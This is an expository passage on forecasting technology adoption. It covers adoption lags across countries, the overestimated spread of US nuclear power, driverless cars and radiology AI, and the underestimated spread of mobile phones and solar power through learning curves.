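Economists have also measured the lag between invention and adoption for many technologies, which gives forecasters a starting point before a new technology has any sales. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner.

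This lag covers only the time until a country starts to use a technology, so wide use there takes longer. It is also an average across rich and poor countries, and the leading countries started much earlier.

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country began using a technology from the shape of its usage curve, rather than looking up the date. In their model, use of a technology grows fastest just after it arrives, and the growth then slows. A country where growth is slowing more sharply than in another at the same moment must therefore have started more recently. For steam and motor ships, this method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The lags range from 25 to 171 years, measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788.

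In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 working version, the method produced unusable estimates for about a third of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology. Most of these estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The reasons included noisy data, civil wars and records that began too late. The average in this version, which is slightly higher at 47 years, therefore covers only the 836 pairs whose curves fit the model.

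A more serious problem with forecasting from the average is that the lags varied widely. Their standard deviation was 39 years, nearly as large as their mean, and their median was only 35 years. Considered alone, differences between countries accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation, and differences between technologies for 66 per cent. Someone forecasting a new technology knows the country but not yet how the technology's lag will compare with those of other technologies. Accounting for the country reduces the standard deviation only to about 33 years.

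Knowing when a technology was invented narrows the range of likely adoption lags somewhat. Comin and Hobijn found that for each decade later a technology was invented, countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt it, and that the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. They also pointed out that this trend can't continue forever. Personal computers, which researchers date to 1973, took about 14 years to reach the average country. If the lag kept falling by 4.3 years per decade, it would be zero for anything invented after about 2006.

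Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Their average lag of 41 years is close to the earlier figure, but it is not an independent check because they used much of the same data and a similar method. They express the trend as a percentage, so the lag never reaches zero. It falls by about 1.1 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented, which means it halves roughly every 62 years. The fall is 0.68 per cent a year in advanced economies and 1.22 per cent in developing ones. The two trend lines cross for technologies invented around 1980, after which developing economies would start using new technologies first. That is hard to believe as a general rule, and is a reason not to extend either line to new inventions.

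Several recent technologies are far from the trend anyway.

| Technology | Start of the lag | What the data measure | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | Telephone lines | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | Electricity produced | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell at Bell Labs | Electricity generated | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | Number of computers | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | Number of cars | 37 |
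| Wind power | 1978, large turbine in Denmark | Electricity generated | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | Number of users | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | People within reach of a network | 2 |

Solar power took longer to reach the average country than the telephone had, although it came 78 years later. Some of the contrast with digital technologies comes from the starting dates, since Fink and colleagues count solar power from a laboratory device and 4G from a finished commercial service. Electric cars were on the road before 1900, and counting from then would add more than seventy years to their lag. (The paper's abstract puts the lag for technologies since 2000 at 15 years. The only two in its results are 3G, at 7 years, and 4G, at 2.)

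### Having a technology and relying on it

A country can start using a technology early and still use very little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated the adoption lag and the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a graph of use against time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down.

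The average adoption lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used technologies about 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones, after allowing for differences in income. Over two centuries the gap in lags narrowed, while the gap in intensity widened. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of that widening, and the differences that mattered in the twentieth century were in intensity. A forecaster in 1900 who correctly predicted when each country would get electricity would therefore have missed much of the later divergence between them.

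Intensity here combines the number of users with how much of the technology each one uses. A low figure could mean that few firms in a country have computers, or that many firms have only one each.

The amount of use also follows a different curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic pattern disappears once the measure includes how much each adopter uses a technology. This makes sense because the share of homes with electricity can't exceed 100 per cent, but the amount each home uses can keep growing. Someone who fits an S-curve to kilowatt-hours will predict a ceiling that may not exist.

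Mobile networks, which people need before they can use mobile services, have clearly spread in developing economies, but the evidence that use has caught up is weak. More recent figures from Fink and colleagues put use in developing economies at 53 per cent of the level in advanced ones across all technologies, but at 110 per cent for 2G mobile networks, 98 per cent for 3G and 135 per cent for 4G. They take this as evidence that poorer countries have skipped landlines and used mobile technology more intensively than rich countries. However, the data for these three technologies cover everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For actual phones, computers and internet users, the figures are 43, 50 and 44 per cent.

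The same caution applies to ChatGPT, the fastest case on record. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. The comparison starts from invention for the telegraph and the car, but from product launch for ChatGPT. ChatGPT also counts as having reached a country once a few people there use it, and they needed only the internet connection they already had. At the other extreme, WIPO reports that clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to reach even 1 per cent of their market. Nuclear power in France did so within 20 years, and direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took 60.

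Whether a forecast counts people who have tried a technology or people who rely on it can move a date by years. Half the market for product A has tried it after 6.6 years. If 80 per cent of the people who try it come to rely on it, and this takes them two years, the share relying on it at time $t$ is $0.8\,F(t-2)$, which reaches one half after 9.7 years. A forecast that "half the market will be using it within eight years" would then be right if "using" means having tried the product, but wrong if it means relying on it. If only 40 per cent of those who try it come to rely on it, the share relying on it never reaches one half, even though the early counts of people who have tried it would be the same.

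## Why some technologies spread more slowly than forecast

An adoption forecast can be wrong by decades even when the technology works. Nuclear power, driverless cars and software that reads medical scans all spread much more slowly than forecasters expected. The common explanation, that the technology worked but cost, law or habit slowed its adoption, fits nuclear power fairly well but driverless cars badly, because for most of the 2010s the cars could not yet do what companies had promised.

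### Nuclear power

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the US, forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor supplies roughly 1 GW. Even the low end of the forecast was more than eight times too high. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994), an article for the government's Energy Information Administration, put capacity at 99 GW, and it has hardly changed since. *Nuclear Power Development* (Bodanski, 2004) lists 98.2 GW for November 2003, and *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World* (Dalton, 2025) gives nearly 97 GW for 2024.

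The Commission's early forecasts had been too low. In 1962 it projected 5 GW of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40 GW by 1980, and the country reached 7.0 and 51.8 GW, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). Utilities ordered so many reactors in the mid-1960s that the high end of each official forecast tended to become the low end of the next, as the magazine *Resources* observed at the time. By 1972 the forecasters had been raising their projections for years.

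They then kept lowering their forecasts for the rest of the decade. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre, recorded the lowest cases in the official forecasts of 1974 and 1975. Lane, a member of its staff, estimated 700 GW in early 1976 (*Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, 1977). In 1979 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, built a scenario from the government's expectations just before the Three Mile Island accident that March.

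| Forecast or scenario | US nuclear capacity in 2000 (GW) |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | 825–1,500 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974, lowest case | 850 |
| Energy Research and Development Administration, 1975, lowest case | 625 |
| Lane, 1976 | 700 |
| GAO, 1979, on expectations before Three Mile Island | 340 |
| Actual | about 98 |

The shorter-range forecasts were also too high. The lowest forecast made in 1974 was 230 GW by 1985, eleven years ahead, but the actual figure was 79.4 GW.

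Part of the error had nothing to do with reactors. Lane explains that forecasters usually began with the total amount of electricity that utilities would generate, converted it into power stations, and then decided how many of those would be nuclear. Any error about electricity therefore carried straight over to nuclear power. Demand for electricity grew by 8.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, but by only 2.9 per cent a year from 1974 to 1993. At the first rate, demand in 2000 would be 8.6 times its 1973 level; at the second, 2.2 times. Someone who extended the old trend would have forecast four times too much nuclear capacity even with the right nuclear share. (If the Commission assumed slower growth than 8.3 per cent, demand explains less of its error.)

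The accident at Three Mile Island can't have started the slump. Official expectations for 2000 had already fallen to 340 GW before it happened, and utilities placed no new orders between 1978 and 1994, when Gielecki and Hewlett wrote. According to Vine's history of reactor development, utilities eventually cancelled about 120 of the reactors they had ordered. GAO also considered a scenario in which the government issued no more construction permits and utilities finished only the plants that already had one. That scenario gave 152 GW, about 50% more than the country got, so utilities were giving up even on plants they already had permission to build.

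The main reason was *cost at scale*. Gielecki and Hewlett compare estimated and final costs for 75 plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and without interest. For plants begun in 1966 and 1967, utilities initially expected to pay $298 and paid $623. For plants begun in 1976 and 1977, they expected to pay $794 and paid $2,132. Utilities had learned to expect higher costs, but costs rose faster than their estimates. Even when a plant was 90 per cent complete, their estimates were about 14 per cent too low.

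Utilities had moved to very large plants before they had much experience with smaller ones. The large plants were expected to be cheaper per kilowatt, but they took so long to build that the delays cost more than the size saved. Most were custom designs, so builders could not repeat what had worked. Regulators also demanded changes during construction, particularly after Three Mile Island, and the new safety rules raised running costs. The average plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990. It is hard to say how much of the added cost came from regulation and how much from the technology, since some of the rules dealt with faults discovered in operating plants.

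Meanwhile the *incumbent improved*, as fossil-fuel plants became cheaper to run. In 1985 fuel, operation and maintenance cost 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour at a nuclear plant and 3.6 cents at a fossil-fuel plant, in 1992 prices. Owners of nuclear plants had counted on this saving to make up for higher construction costs. By 1992 it had disappeared, because the fossil-fuel figure had fallen to 2.3 cents while the nuclear figure had fallen only slightly, to between 2.2 and 2.3 cents.

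Nuclear power also lacked a *complement*, a permanent place for its spent fuel. When utilities built most of the reactors, they expected to store the fuel briefly and then send it away for reprocessing, but reprocessing never became an option in the United States. The government planned instead to open an underground repository in 1998, then postponed the opening to 2003 and later to 2010. Utilities kept their reactors running by storing the fuel on site, so the lack of a repository probably hindered new plants more than existing ones. But Minnesota's state commission allowed one utility only seven years' worth of extra storage because it feared the site would become permanent.

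French planners also overestimated demand. In 1973 they expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985, but it used 303. According to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, the state utility still did not cancel a single reactor order, and the country ended up with far too much capacity. Weak demand stopped American utilities, which had to worry about recovering their money, but it did not stop a state company committed to its programme.

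France also shows that the capability forecast was right in one sense, because a country could build dozens of reactors and run on them. But the American forecasts assumed more. Lane expected plants to produce 70 per cent of their maximum output over a year, but from 1973 to 1987 the US average exceeded 60 per cent in only two years. Corrosion and cracking were worse than engineers had expected. Eleven reactors needed new steam generators after about eleven years on average, although some of these had been designed to last forty. This technical error was real but small compared with an eightfold miss. The forecasters were much further out if the capability is defined as producing electricity from reactors at a lower total cost than from coal.

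### Driverless cars

In 1974 *U.S. News and World Report* published a book of forecasts for the end of the century, including "no hands" driving on motorways at 100 miles an hour, according to City Journal. The forecasts of the 2010s came from companies with test cars on the road. In August 2016 Ford said that by 2021 it would have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers in a commercial service. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Neither forecast came true, and Ford closed its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

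The evidence is unusually clear that Musk's promise failed because he overestimated what Tesla's software would be able to do. He was counting on cars that customers already owned, which Tesla would turn into robotaxis with a software update. Nobody had to build a new factory or persuade a million people to buy a new product, so most of the usual adoption lag was absent. He said that regulators would have to agree, but in 2020 the software still needed a driver to watch it, and regulatory approval could not have changed that.

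People believed such promises partly because a demonstration reveals very little about *the last per cent of reliability*. Suppose a car needs help at random, on average $r$ times per mile. The chance that it drives $m$ miles without help is

$$P=e^{-rm}.$$

Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi service. Its cars sometimes stop and send a request for guidance to staff at a remote centre. They did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per thousand miles, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At that rate, a car would complete a ten-mile demonstration without help 95 per cent of the time. A car that needed help ten times as often would still do so 61 per cent of the time. An audience that saw one perfect drive could not tell which of the two cars it had watched, but a fleet of the worse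 cars would need ten times as many remote staff.

These stops are mostly a matter of expense and inconvenience. Deaths are much rarer and so take much longer to measure. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that a driverless fleet does better, an operator that has had no deaths at all needs enough miles $m$ that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had at least one death with 95 per cent probability:

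$$e^{-m/10^8}=0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m=10^8\ln 20\approx 300\text{ million miles}.$$

Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in that quarter, so at that rate it would need nine quarters to complete the test. A test fleet of the 2010s would have needed far longer. Any death would lengthen the test, and after a major software change the earlier miles might no longer count.

Smaller collisions provide evidence about safety sooner. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which California's regulator has published comparable figures. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, so this rate can't be converted into a rate of serious injuries.

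Waymo's driverless taxi service is now operating but still small. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 2 September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service area in five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Californians took about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September, 50 per cent more than a year before. But growth has been uneven. The September figure was only 8 per cent above the previous peak in April, and there were fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and began to return to them only at the end of July.

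Cost has also become a problem. Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their California miles without a passenger that quarter, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet had grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing its cars for new territory, but the data can't show which. Empty cars also need remote help, so Waymo pays for the driving and the remote staff without earning a fare.

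*Licensing* seems to matter less at the moment, at least in California. In mid-August the regulator approved service across 18 counties, and the area in Waymo's filings grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. Waymo said it would expand gradually. It is now allowed to serve a larger area than it does, which is the opposite of what one would expect if regulators were the main obstacle.

So the promises failed mostly because the cars were not capable enough. Waymo's service is also more limited than a car that can drive itself anywhere, since it works in chosen areas, with people on call, and for part of 2026 without freeways. As with the video telephone, the adoption lag depends on the starting date. The lag is much shorter if it is counted from the first car reliable enough to carry strangers with nobody at the wheel instead of from the first impressive demonstration, but the error about capability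 is then larger.

### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans within five years. He allowed that it might take ten years. The economist Gans, who was in the room, remembers that none of the other AI researchers on stage objected.

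Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what the software could do from his advice to stop training radiologists. The two need different evidence, because the advice was sound only if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists, which is a forecast of impact rather than capability. Specialist training in radiology often takes five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have finished in about 2021 or 2022. For the advice to be sound, demand would have had to fall almost as soon as the software worked.

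Demand for radiologists rose instead. An economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the number practising in the United States grew by about 10 per cent over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026 a recruiting firm counted 7,469 open jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

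By early 2026 the Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and three-quarters of them were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. One tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

Whether Hinton's prediction came true depends on what the software had to do better. According to Knowable Magazine, he was right, and AI now matches or exceeds physicians. The law firm Reed Smith is more guarded. It reports that many models equal or beat radiologists on narrow tasks under controlled conditions, but that the cleared tools cluster around a few common diagnoses, such as breast cancer and stroke, and that success on tests has been hard to turn into results in practice. A thousand cleared tools don't amount to one system that can read any scan. Clearance also doesn't prove that a tool outperforms radiologists, since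 some tools only draft reports or move urgent cases up the queue. Hinton seems to have been right about particular kinds of image but, even at the end of his ten years, too early about image reading as a whole.

Hinton has since given a similar account, telling the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient.

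Even a correct capability forecast would not have justified the prescription, because radiology is a *job made of many tasks*. Radiologists also consult other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures themselves. Let $s$ be the share of working time that goes on reading scans and writing reports, let software make that part $k$ times as fast, and let the number of cases be $D$ times what it was. The number of radiologists that hospitals need, relative to before, is then

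$$R=D\left[(1-s)+\frac{s}{k}\right].$$

If reading takes 40 per cent of the time and software doubles its speed (both numbers are invented), each case takes 20 per cent less work. Radiology caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, so $D=1.25$ and $R=1.25\times0.8=1$, which means hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. If software took over the reading entirely, $R$ would be 0.75, and hospitals would still need three-quarters as many. The result depends heavily on $s$, the share of time spent reading. If that share were 90 per cent, full automation of reading would leave hospitals needing only about one-eighth as many radiologists.

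Some of the growth in $D$ may come from AI, which has made scans faster and cheaper to produce, but more of it probably comes from an ageing population and wider health insurance. The software may have saved labour even though employment rose, because hospitals might have been even shorter of radiologists without it.

*Liability and payment rules* limit $k$ however capable the software is. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable for a diagnosis that software missed. But these rules may partly reflect doubts about reliability, so they are not wholly separate from capability. A system with a long record of beating radiologists on every kind of scan would make the payment rule harder to defend.

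### The causes compared

The table lists the causes except weak demand for electricity, which is specific to nuclear power. For each cause, the last column gives a question that someone could have asked before the forecast failed.

| Cause of slow adoption | Clearest case | Question for the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at scale | Nuclear construction | Is the price of finished projects falling, or only the estimates? |
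| The last per cent of reliability | Driverless cars | How often does it fail over millions of uses, and what does a failure cost? |
| Liability and licensing | Radiology | Who has to sign for each use, and who pays for an error? |
| Missing complements | Nuclear waste | What else has to exist, and is anyone building it? |
| Improving incumbents | Fossil-fuel plants | How good will the old method be by the forecast date? |
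| Jobs made of many tasks | Radiology | How much of the working time does the device save? |

Wide use generally requires all six obstacles to be overcome well enough, which may explain why sensible people so often forecast it too early. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each obstacle has an 80 per cent chance of being overcome by some date. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them will be overcome by then is only $0.8^6$, or about 26 per cent, even though each one is likely to be.

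The obstacles are not really independent. A more reliable car is easier to license and insure, and it needs fewer remote staff, so progress on one obstacle helps with others. That raises the true figure above 26 per cent, though never above 80. Because of the same dependence, a forecaster who overestimates a device's reliability will also expect regulators, insurers and customers to accept it too soon. When they don't, they will seem to have caused the delay.

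## Why some technologies spread faster than forecast

Other technologies have spread faster than forecasters expected. In the early 1980s telephone companies thought mobile phones would remain a small market, and for more than a decade energy planners expected far less solar power than the world built. Both technologies already worked, so these were errors about adoption. Forecasters underestimated how far prices would fall and how many people would buy at the lower price.

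### Mobile phones in the United States

The best-known forecast of this kind was that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. The actual number was nearly 110 million, according to Census Bureau figures in InternetNews' *Wireless Broadband Changing Face of Telecom*, or about 120 times the forecast.

In the popular version of the story, which WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* repeats, the consulting firm McKinsey made the forecast for AT&T in 1980, and AT&T decided that mobile phones had little future. The number is better supported than the rest of the story. The earliest traceable account, the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* from August 1993, credits an unnamed "consultant's study" of the early 1980s. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in about 1994, credit Bell Labs. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company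 history from about 2003, says that in 1981 the cable television entrepreneur Craig McCaw came across a projection that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator.

These accounts may all be true, since AT&T could have filed a consultant's figure that Bell Labs also used. But they appeared roughly a decade or more after the forecast, none reproduces the document, and neither of the two oldest mentions McKinsey. AT&T probably had a forecast of 900,000, but it is uncertain who wrote it and how they arrived at it.

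The claim that the forecast made AT&T give up on mobile phones is weaker still. The Los Angeles Times reports only that it "apparently" persuaded executives to play down the technology. But Frenkiel (2010), one of the Bell Labs engineers who designed the first American cellular system, recalls in *Creating Cellular* that AT&T committed to a nationwide network in 1971 and later set up a subsidiary to build it. AT&T lost that business in 1984, when an antitrust settlement made its local telephone companies independent and the cellular networks went with them. A low forecast may have made the loss easier to accept.

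McCaw used the same forecast to reach the opposite decision. In the early 1980s a cellular licence cost about $4.50 per resident of the area it covered. If 900,000 Americans subscribed, split equally between the two licensed companies in each area, each company would have one subscriber for every 620 or so residents, and its licence would have cost about $2,800 per subscriber. The typical subscriber in 1985 paid $197 a month, so about fourteen months of bills would have covered the licence, though not the network. McCaw borrowed heavily to buy licences, and WINLAB reports that he used AT&T's data to project cash flows for his bankers. By 1989 he was paying $350 per resident. The National Research Council judges forecasts by whether they lead to better decisions, and by that standard AT&T's forecast was a good one for McCaw.

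Motorola's forecast is better documented. In November 1980 the magazine *Electronic Business* printed the company's projection of 207,399 mobile phones in ten major US markets in 2000. Time's *Shocker: In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be in 2000* compares this with 109 million users nationwide, which is unfair because the projection covered only ten markets. If those markets had a quarter of the country's users (an assumption), Motorola's figure was about 130 times too low. It is also unclear whether Motorola meant phones in use or phones sold, but the figure was far too low either way.

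Later forecasters knew much more and still guessed too low.

| Forecast of US subscribers | Year forecast | Forecast (millions) | Actual (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many early estimates | 1990 | under 1 | about 5 |
| Analysts in 1993 | 1997 | 25 | about 55 |
| Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, December 1998 | 2008 | 183 | about 270 |

The first two forecasts come from a 1999 trade article that Hill (2020) reprinted in *#TBT*. According to that article, early forecasters had assumed that only 1 or 2 per cent of people would ever subscribe. The third comes from an investment bank analyst who, Gregson (1999) reported, had "once again" had to raise his forecast. Each time, forecasters started from the new, higher number of subscribers and expected growth to slow sooner than it did.

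In 1971 AT&T estimated that it could offer cellular service within about five years, but commercial service started only in October 1983. Frenkiel blames disputes over AT&T's monopoly, since the development itself went smoothly. The market eventually grew much larger than even the most optimistic predictions of AT&T's engineers. Moving every forecast date in the same direction would therefore not have corrected both errors.

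Falling prices explain much of why forecasts of mobile phone use were too low. Sheth and Sisodia put the cost of a handheld phone at about $4,000 in the mid-1980s and under $100 a decade later, and many companies gave phones away to people who signed a service contract. Monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $197 in 1985 to about $70. The FCC put the average bill at $39.88 by 1998. Business users bought 71 per cent of the phones sold in 1988, but personal use grew as prices fell, and by 1994 slightly more customers had a phone for personal use than for business. A forecast based on an accurate count of the executives and tradesmen willing to pay $197 a month could still have missed most of the market.

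There were early signs that demand for mobile phones was stronger than expected. Gregson's *Cellular licenses* reports that the Chicago operator projected 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers in the first year but took an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 orders in the first week. Other countries were further ahead. In 1991 Sweden had about 70 subscribers per thousand people and the United States had 30, according to the consultancy Arthur D. Little (1992), and Swedes were adding more mobile phones than landlines. Yet in 1993 American analysts expected even the leading US markets to reach only 13 to 19 per cent of people by 2004.

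### Phones where there were no landlines

Mobile phones began as a product for rich countries. The countries that launched cellular service in 1984 had an average income of $14,500 per person. Sheth and Sisodia cite an estimate that this average would fall to $600 for the countries launching in 1998. They expected the poorest countries to use mobile networks instead of landlines.

One reason was that a single mast serves everyone within range, while a landline company has to run a wire to each house. Another was that a mobile phone was usually a household's second telephone in a rich country, but its first in a village without wires. Villagers without a phone had to make a long trip, send a letter or go without contact, so people with low incomes could have good reason to spend a large share of their income on one.

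Competition also mattered. In *The Continuing Expansion of World Wireless Subscribers*, Shosteck (1995) argued that many developing countries had restricted competition in the mid-1980s but had since opened their markets, while incomes were rising. He forecast 400 to 800 million subscribers worldwide by the end of 2000. The world had just under 80 million at the end of 1995, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), so his range implied growth of 38 to 58 per cent a year for five years. The total in 2000 was about 740 million, near the top of his range. He had assumed that current growth rates would continue, which was more accurate over those five years than assuming that the market would saturate.

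Other forecasts were lower. Sheth and Sisodia report that the industry widely expected "well over 100 million" mobile subscribers worldwide by 1998, a figure they thought conservative. ITU figures imply that the nine operators that were largest in 1999 already had about 105 million subscribers between them in 1998. The largest, China Telecom, had 39.1 million in 1999, 66 per cent more than a year earlier.

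That was still only about 3 subscribers for every hundred people in China. Japan's largest operator had 30.8 million in a country with a tenth of the population. Poor countries adopted mobile phones early and quickly by the standards of earlier technologies, but remained well behind rich ones in phones per person, as the later figures from Fink and colleagues also show. Having few landlines was not the only thing that mattered. The digital standard GSM was an instant success in South Africa and spread more slowly in Australia, but mobile phone use also grew much faster in Britain, Germany and Italy than in France, a difference the ITU could not explain.

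### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In its 2010 outlook the world had about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2024. The world passed that total in early 2015, nine years ahead of the outlook. In 2024 alone it added roughly 600 gigawatts, by the count of the trade body SolarPower Europe, which is more than three times what the IEA's scenario had for all the panels ever installed. (A gigawatt of panels produces much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of reactors, because the sun does not always shine.)

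The IEA repeated the error in later outlooks. Each started from a higher level of solar capacity, but for most of the 2010s the central scenario showed yearly additions staying roughly flat. Actual additions rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 50 in 2015 and about 600 in 2024.

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. In its central scenario of those years, it projected what would follow from the policies that governments had adopted or announced. Extra panels installed because of a later subsidy did not make the scenario wrong, because the IEA had never claimed that policy would stay the same.

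This is a fair answer to any single miss. Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity and China's support for its manufacturers did a great deal to expand the industry, and nobody could have read all of that support off the statute book in advance. It is a weaker answer to a run of misses in the same direction. If governments keep strengthening their policies, someone who wants to know how many panels there will be should expect them to do so again. Policy also depends on price, because a solar target costs a government less when panels are cheap. A scenario that holds policy fixed therefore leaves out some of the effect of falling costs. Many readers nevertheless used the central scenario as a forecast, which the IEA had said it was not. (Since 2012 the IEA has also published explicit forecasts of renewable capacity, but these look only about five years ahead.)

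### Costs that fall as production grows

For many manufactured goods, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This percentage is the *learning rate*. If $X$ is the total number of units ever made, $C$ the cost of the latest one, and $\ell$ the learning rate, then

$$C=C_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-b},\qquad b=-\log_2(1-\ell).$$

Solar panels have had a learning rate of about 20 per cent, which gives $b=0.32$. After ten doublings, cumulative production has grown 1,024-fold and the cost is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent of what it was. Suppose a forecaster expects cumulative production only to triple. That is 1.58 doublings, so the predicted cost falls only to $0.8^{1.58}$, or about 70 per cent of what it was. Few new buyers appear at that price, so the forecast of low production looks reasonable. The forecaster has derived a high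 price from an assumption of low adoption and then used that price to justify the assumption, a mistake that nothing in the calculation reveals.

How much this matters depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose yearly sales rise in proportion to $C^{-\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand: if $\varepsilon=2$, halving the price makes sales four times as large. Setting $X_0=1$, and writing $k$ for sales in the first year,

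$$\frac{dX}{dt}=k\,X^{b\varepsilon}.$$

If $b\varepsilon=0$, sales stay flat, as in the IEA's scenarios. If $b\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1, sales rise every year but at a falling percentage rate. If $b\varepsilon=1$, sales grow exponentially, which requires an elasticity of about 3.1 when the learning rate is 20 per cent. The table shows the position after twenty years if yearly sales start at a fifth of everything made so far.

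| Elasticity of demand | Cumulative production after 20 years (start = 1) | Unit cost (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 | 45 |
| 3.1 | 55 | 28 |

Forecasters who agreed about the technology and its learning rate could therefore differ elevenfold in how much of it they expected there to be. In practice, the elasticity changes as the price falls. It may be low while only specialists can afford the product, then jump when the price drops below that of the usual alternative.

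An industry can have a steady learning rate even if production has no effect on cost. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, $X=e^{gt}$, while cost falls exponentially for an unrelated reason, such as advances in another industry, so that $C=e^{-mt}$. Then $C=X^{-m/g}$, which is the learning formula with $b=m/g$. Past data on a steadily growing industry can't distinguish this explanation from one in which production lowers cost. The difference matters if production speeds up, because cost should then fall faster only if production was lowering it. Under either explanation, a forecaster who assumes a nearly constant price is wrong.

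In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives, Mealy and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models that economists use to study climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none was as high as 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. At the average projected rate, the cost in 2020 would have been 77 per cent of its 2010 level, but it was about 20 per cent.

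Their own method extends the historical relation between cost and cumulative production and adds random shocks, so it gives a range of future costs with probabilities, and the range widens with time. They judged how wide it should be from tests in which researchers had applied such methods to the early data for more than fifty technologies and compared the results with what happened later. They then calculated the cost of the world's energy under a fast transition away from fossil fuels, a slow one and none, and found that the fast one would probably save many trillions of dollars, even before counting damage from climate change.

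Way and colleagues forecast cost for a given path of adoption. They chose the fast path to see what it would cost and did not predict that the world would take it. Local opposition or a shortage of grid connections could prevent fast adoption even if solar panels were almost free. Their tests also had to use technologies with long records of cost and production, and few products that failed early have such records. A forecaster who applies the method to something new therefore assumes that it will not fail early. Nuclear power shows the risk of relying on the method, since its construction costs rose as utilities built more of it.

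### Other causes of fast adoption

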